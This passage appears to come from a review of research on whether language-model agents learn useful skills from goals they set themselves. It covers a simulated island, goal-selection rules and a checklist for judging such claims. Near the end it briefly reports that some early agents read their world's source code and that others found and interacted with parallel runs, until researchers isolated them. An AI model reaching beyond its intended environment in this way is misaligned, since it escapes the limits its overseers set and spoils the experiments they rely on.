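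These experiments provide convincing evidence about the three agents but weaker evidence about agents in general, because the researchers selected the cases and all five repeats started from the same memory.

#### A technique the designers did not know about

A block thrown straight up from the ground at full speed doesn't reach the top of the Spire. During their 30 hours, six agents discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump also keeps the speed of the jump and flies much higher. The island's designers didn't know that their simulator allowed this. A coding assistant had added the rule without being asked when it wrote the simulator.

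One agent tested whether a thrown block inherits the thrower's speed. If it does, a block thrown while the agent is descending should peak lower than one thrown from the ground. The block peaked at a height of 8.07 units, compared with 8.77 from the ground, even though the agent released it from higher up.

The designers didn't know about this trick, so it is very unlikely that they steered the agents toward it. But the idea wasn't new, because objects in the real world also keep the speed of whoever throws them, and language models are trained on plenty of physics text. The agents learned only that the island followed this rule. The rock that produces cubes is therefore better evidence that the agents learned from experience, even though the designers planted it.

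#### False beliefs

Agent 7 knew how to break the rock but was still one of the weakest tower builders. Its notes included the claim that placing blocks by hand was unreliable and that towers had to be built by throwing. When the researchers deleted this claim, the agent's score for the tallest tower went up significantly.

Agent 12 measured the height of a jump at about two centimetres, labelled this finding as verified, and advised its future self not to waste time on climbing. It never got onto a platform in 30 hours or in the tests, although other agents often climbed by jumping. Its memory file included instructions to separate what it had verified from what it suspected, but these didn't help once it had stopped jumping.

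Average performance can therefore improve even if play makes some agents worse. The tabletop robot's owner has only one robot, so they should care about the chance that it turns out like agent 12.

#### What the island study leaves out

The study had no comparison agents that spent 30 hours on something other than goals they chose themselves. An agent that tried every action on every object in turn, or worked through a list of assigned building jobs, might have learned as much or more. The study therefore shows that 30 hours of experience improved performance, but not how much of the benefit came from the agents choosing their own goals.

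The tests also resembled what some agents had practised. They used the same island and objects. Eight of the thirteen agents had already stood on the Spire, and four had built a tower of at least ten blocks. Nobody had assigned these goals before the test, but an agent that had chosen to climb the Spire was already familiar with part of the problem when asked to put things there. Testing the agents on a second island with different rules would show whether they had also become better at exploring.

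### Self-chosen goals against outside reward

*Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning* (Åström, Topp and Malec, 2025) makes the missing comparison at equal effort, but for much simpler agents, trained from scratch in three small simulated worlds. One kind of agent learned from the world's own reward. The other never saw that reward and instead chose a situation it might observe, tried to reach it, and relabelled its attempts so that it could also learn from the failures. The researchers then gave this second kind the world's official goal and compared the two kinds after the same number of training steps.

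In Cliff Walking, the agent has to cross a grid without stepping off a cliff. Over eight runs of each method, agents that chose their own goals fell off more often early in training than reward-trained agents, since nothing penalised them for falling, but they settled on the best route slightly sooner.

In Frozen Lake, the ground is so slippery that a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. The agents with self-chosen goals took two to three times as long as the other agents to reach a similar level. Neither kind reached the best possible average reward, about 0.7, and there were only four runs of each method.

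In the third world, a car sits in a valley between two hills, with a small reward on the low hill and a large one on the high hill. The car has to build up momentum to reach the high hill. Agents with self-chosen goals reached it occasionally but didn't retain the ability. Reward-trained agents reached it in two of eight runs and learned to reach it more consistently in only one of those.

This is good evidence that an agent can learn to solve a task without being rewarded for it, sometimes with no disadvantage. The agents had no language model, so they couldn't have known the answer before training. But the official goal was one of the situations they could choose during training, so it wasn't strictly a held-out task. The worlds were also tiny. Cliff Walking has 48 squares, and an agent can practise reaching all 38 of the reachable ones, but it couldn't practise reaching every possible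 situation in a kitchen.

#### Random goals and unstable skills

Åström and colleagues compared three ways of choosing goals: at random, by novelty, and by closeness to a target success rate. The weight of a goal under the last rule was

w = 1/(|p − p*| + 0.01)ⁿ

where p is the success rate so far, p* is the target rate, and n controls how strongly the agent prefers goals near the target. With p* = 0.5 and n = 1, a goal with a success rate of 0.5 has a weight of 100, and one with a rate of 0.9 has a weight of about 2.4. On the slippery lake, some goals stay near the target rate however well the agent plays, so it kept practising them after it had nothing left to learn. This was the only rule that did clearly worse there, for the same reason that a rule favouring intermediate difficulty would send the tabletop robot back to the random bounce.

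Random choice worked well in these experiments but achieved almost nothing for RATs. One likely reason is that in a small world with relabelling, nearly any goal produces useful data about all the others. RATs had only 50 rounds, so each wasted round was a noticeable loss.

In the lake and the valley, average success over many goals improved steadily, but success at individual goals rose and fell during training. Chance may explain some of this on the lake. Movement in the valley isn't random, so there the agent was probably forgetting how to reach goals it had learned. A robot trained this way could be better on average after its free hour and still fail at the spoon, because practice happened to end when its success at that goal was low.

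The format of the goals caused another problem. In the valley, a goal specified both a position and a speed, while the real task was to get past a certain point at any speed, so the agent was practising a narrower skill than the test required.

### What each study compared

None of these four studies made all the comparisons, but they miss different ones.

| Study | No practice | Random alternative | Equal effort on the target | Removal of what the agent learned |
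|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman and Stanley | No | Random selection of networks | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Random tasks, in LIBERO-PRO only | Extra retries, but no practice | The whole library |
| Cloos and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Single items, in three agents |
| Åström and colleagues | No | Random goals | Yes | No |

No study in the table compares self-chosen goals with random movement, so these studies don't show whether the goals are better.

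### What a language model brings to its play

The agents on the island and in RATs started with a great deal of knowledge about blocks, drawers and experiments. The agents without practice used the same models, so this knowledge doesn't explain the improvement. It may explain why the play was productive, because a model with knowledge of controlled experiments can learn more from an hour of playing with a rock than one without it. The results may therefore not carry over to agents that start with less knowledge.

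These results may not carry over to other language models. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6, and both groups did a much narrower range of things. Only one agent reported reaching the Spire. All thirteen agents in the four tests used the same Claude model, so the evidence of learning comes from that model alone, and newer models could do better or worse.

The prompts encouraged exploration, too. The island agents had a file stating that they were naturally curious, got bored easily and loved learning new things. When Cloos and colleagues removed this file and shortened the system prompt for five more agents, they saw no clear difference in the range of activities. However, they report test scores only for agents that had the file. All the agents also had instructions for recording useful techniques, and whenever a main-run agent stopped, an automatic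 message prompted it to continue with whatever it chose to do. RATs's prompts also call for exploratory tasks.

This matters a lot for the claim that machines play spontaneously, but less for the tabletop robot's owner, who can write the same prompt. The owner mainly needs to know whether the robot learns anything useful during the hour with that prompt.

Developers commonly train language models with rewards for completing tasks, so some of what looks like free exploration could be a habit from that training. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) found that this kind of training doesn't guarantee good exploration. When agents were given time to explore before each task, models trained only on tasks often did worse after exploring, while models that had also been rewarded for exploring did better. The models had to learn to explore well, and in this case they learned it from rewards.

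*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) compares language models with the rats that explored mazes without food. After a training phase without rewards, its models improved somewhat at mathematics and more at operating computer interfaces. Adding rewards afterwards made them slightly better at the interface tasks than models trained with rewards throughout. But developers had already trained these models to follow instructions, so only the new phase was free of rewards.

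Sloman distinguishes a mechanism's origin from its operation, and by that distinction such models can still adopt goals without expecting a reward. But experiments with them can't show that such an agent can be built without rewards. Only Åström and colleagues began with untrained agents, and even those agents learned from a signal that marked when they reached a goal they had chosen.

Agents can also gain knowledge in ways unrelated to play. In early runs on the island, some agents read the source code that defined their world, and others found parallel runs and began interacting with them. Cloos and colleagues then isolated each agent from the simulator's code, the other runs and the internet. Without this isolation, the notes on breaking the rock would have been weak evidence that the agents had learned through play.

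### A checklist for new claims

For any new report that an agent learned something useful from goals of its own, a reader can ask:

- Did the agent face tasks that it had not practised, preferably in a different setting?
- How did an identical agent do without any practice?
- How did an agent do that moved at random, or pursued random goals, for the same time?
- What would the same time or computation have achieved if the agent had spent it on the test tasks?
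- Did the gain disappear when the researchers removed what the agent had learned?
- How many agents played separately, and did any of them get worse?
- Did anything besides play change, such as the prompt or the system that carries out the tasks?
- Could the agent have known the answer already, or found it somewhere other than in its own attempts?
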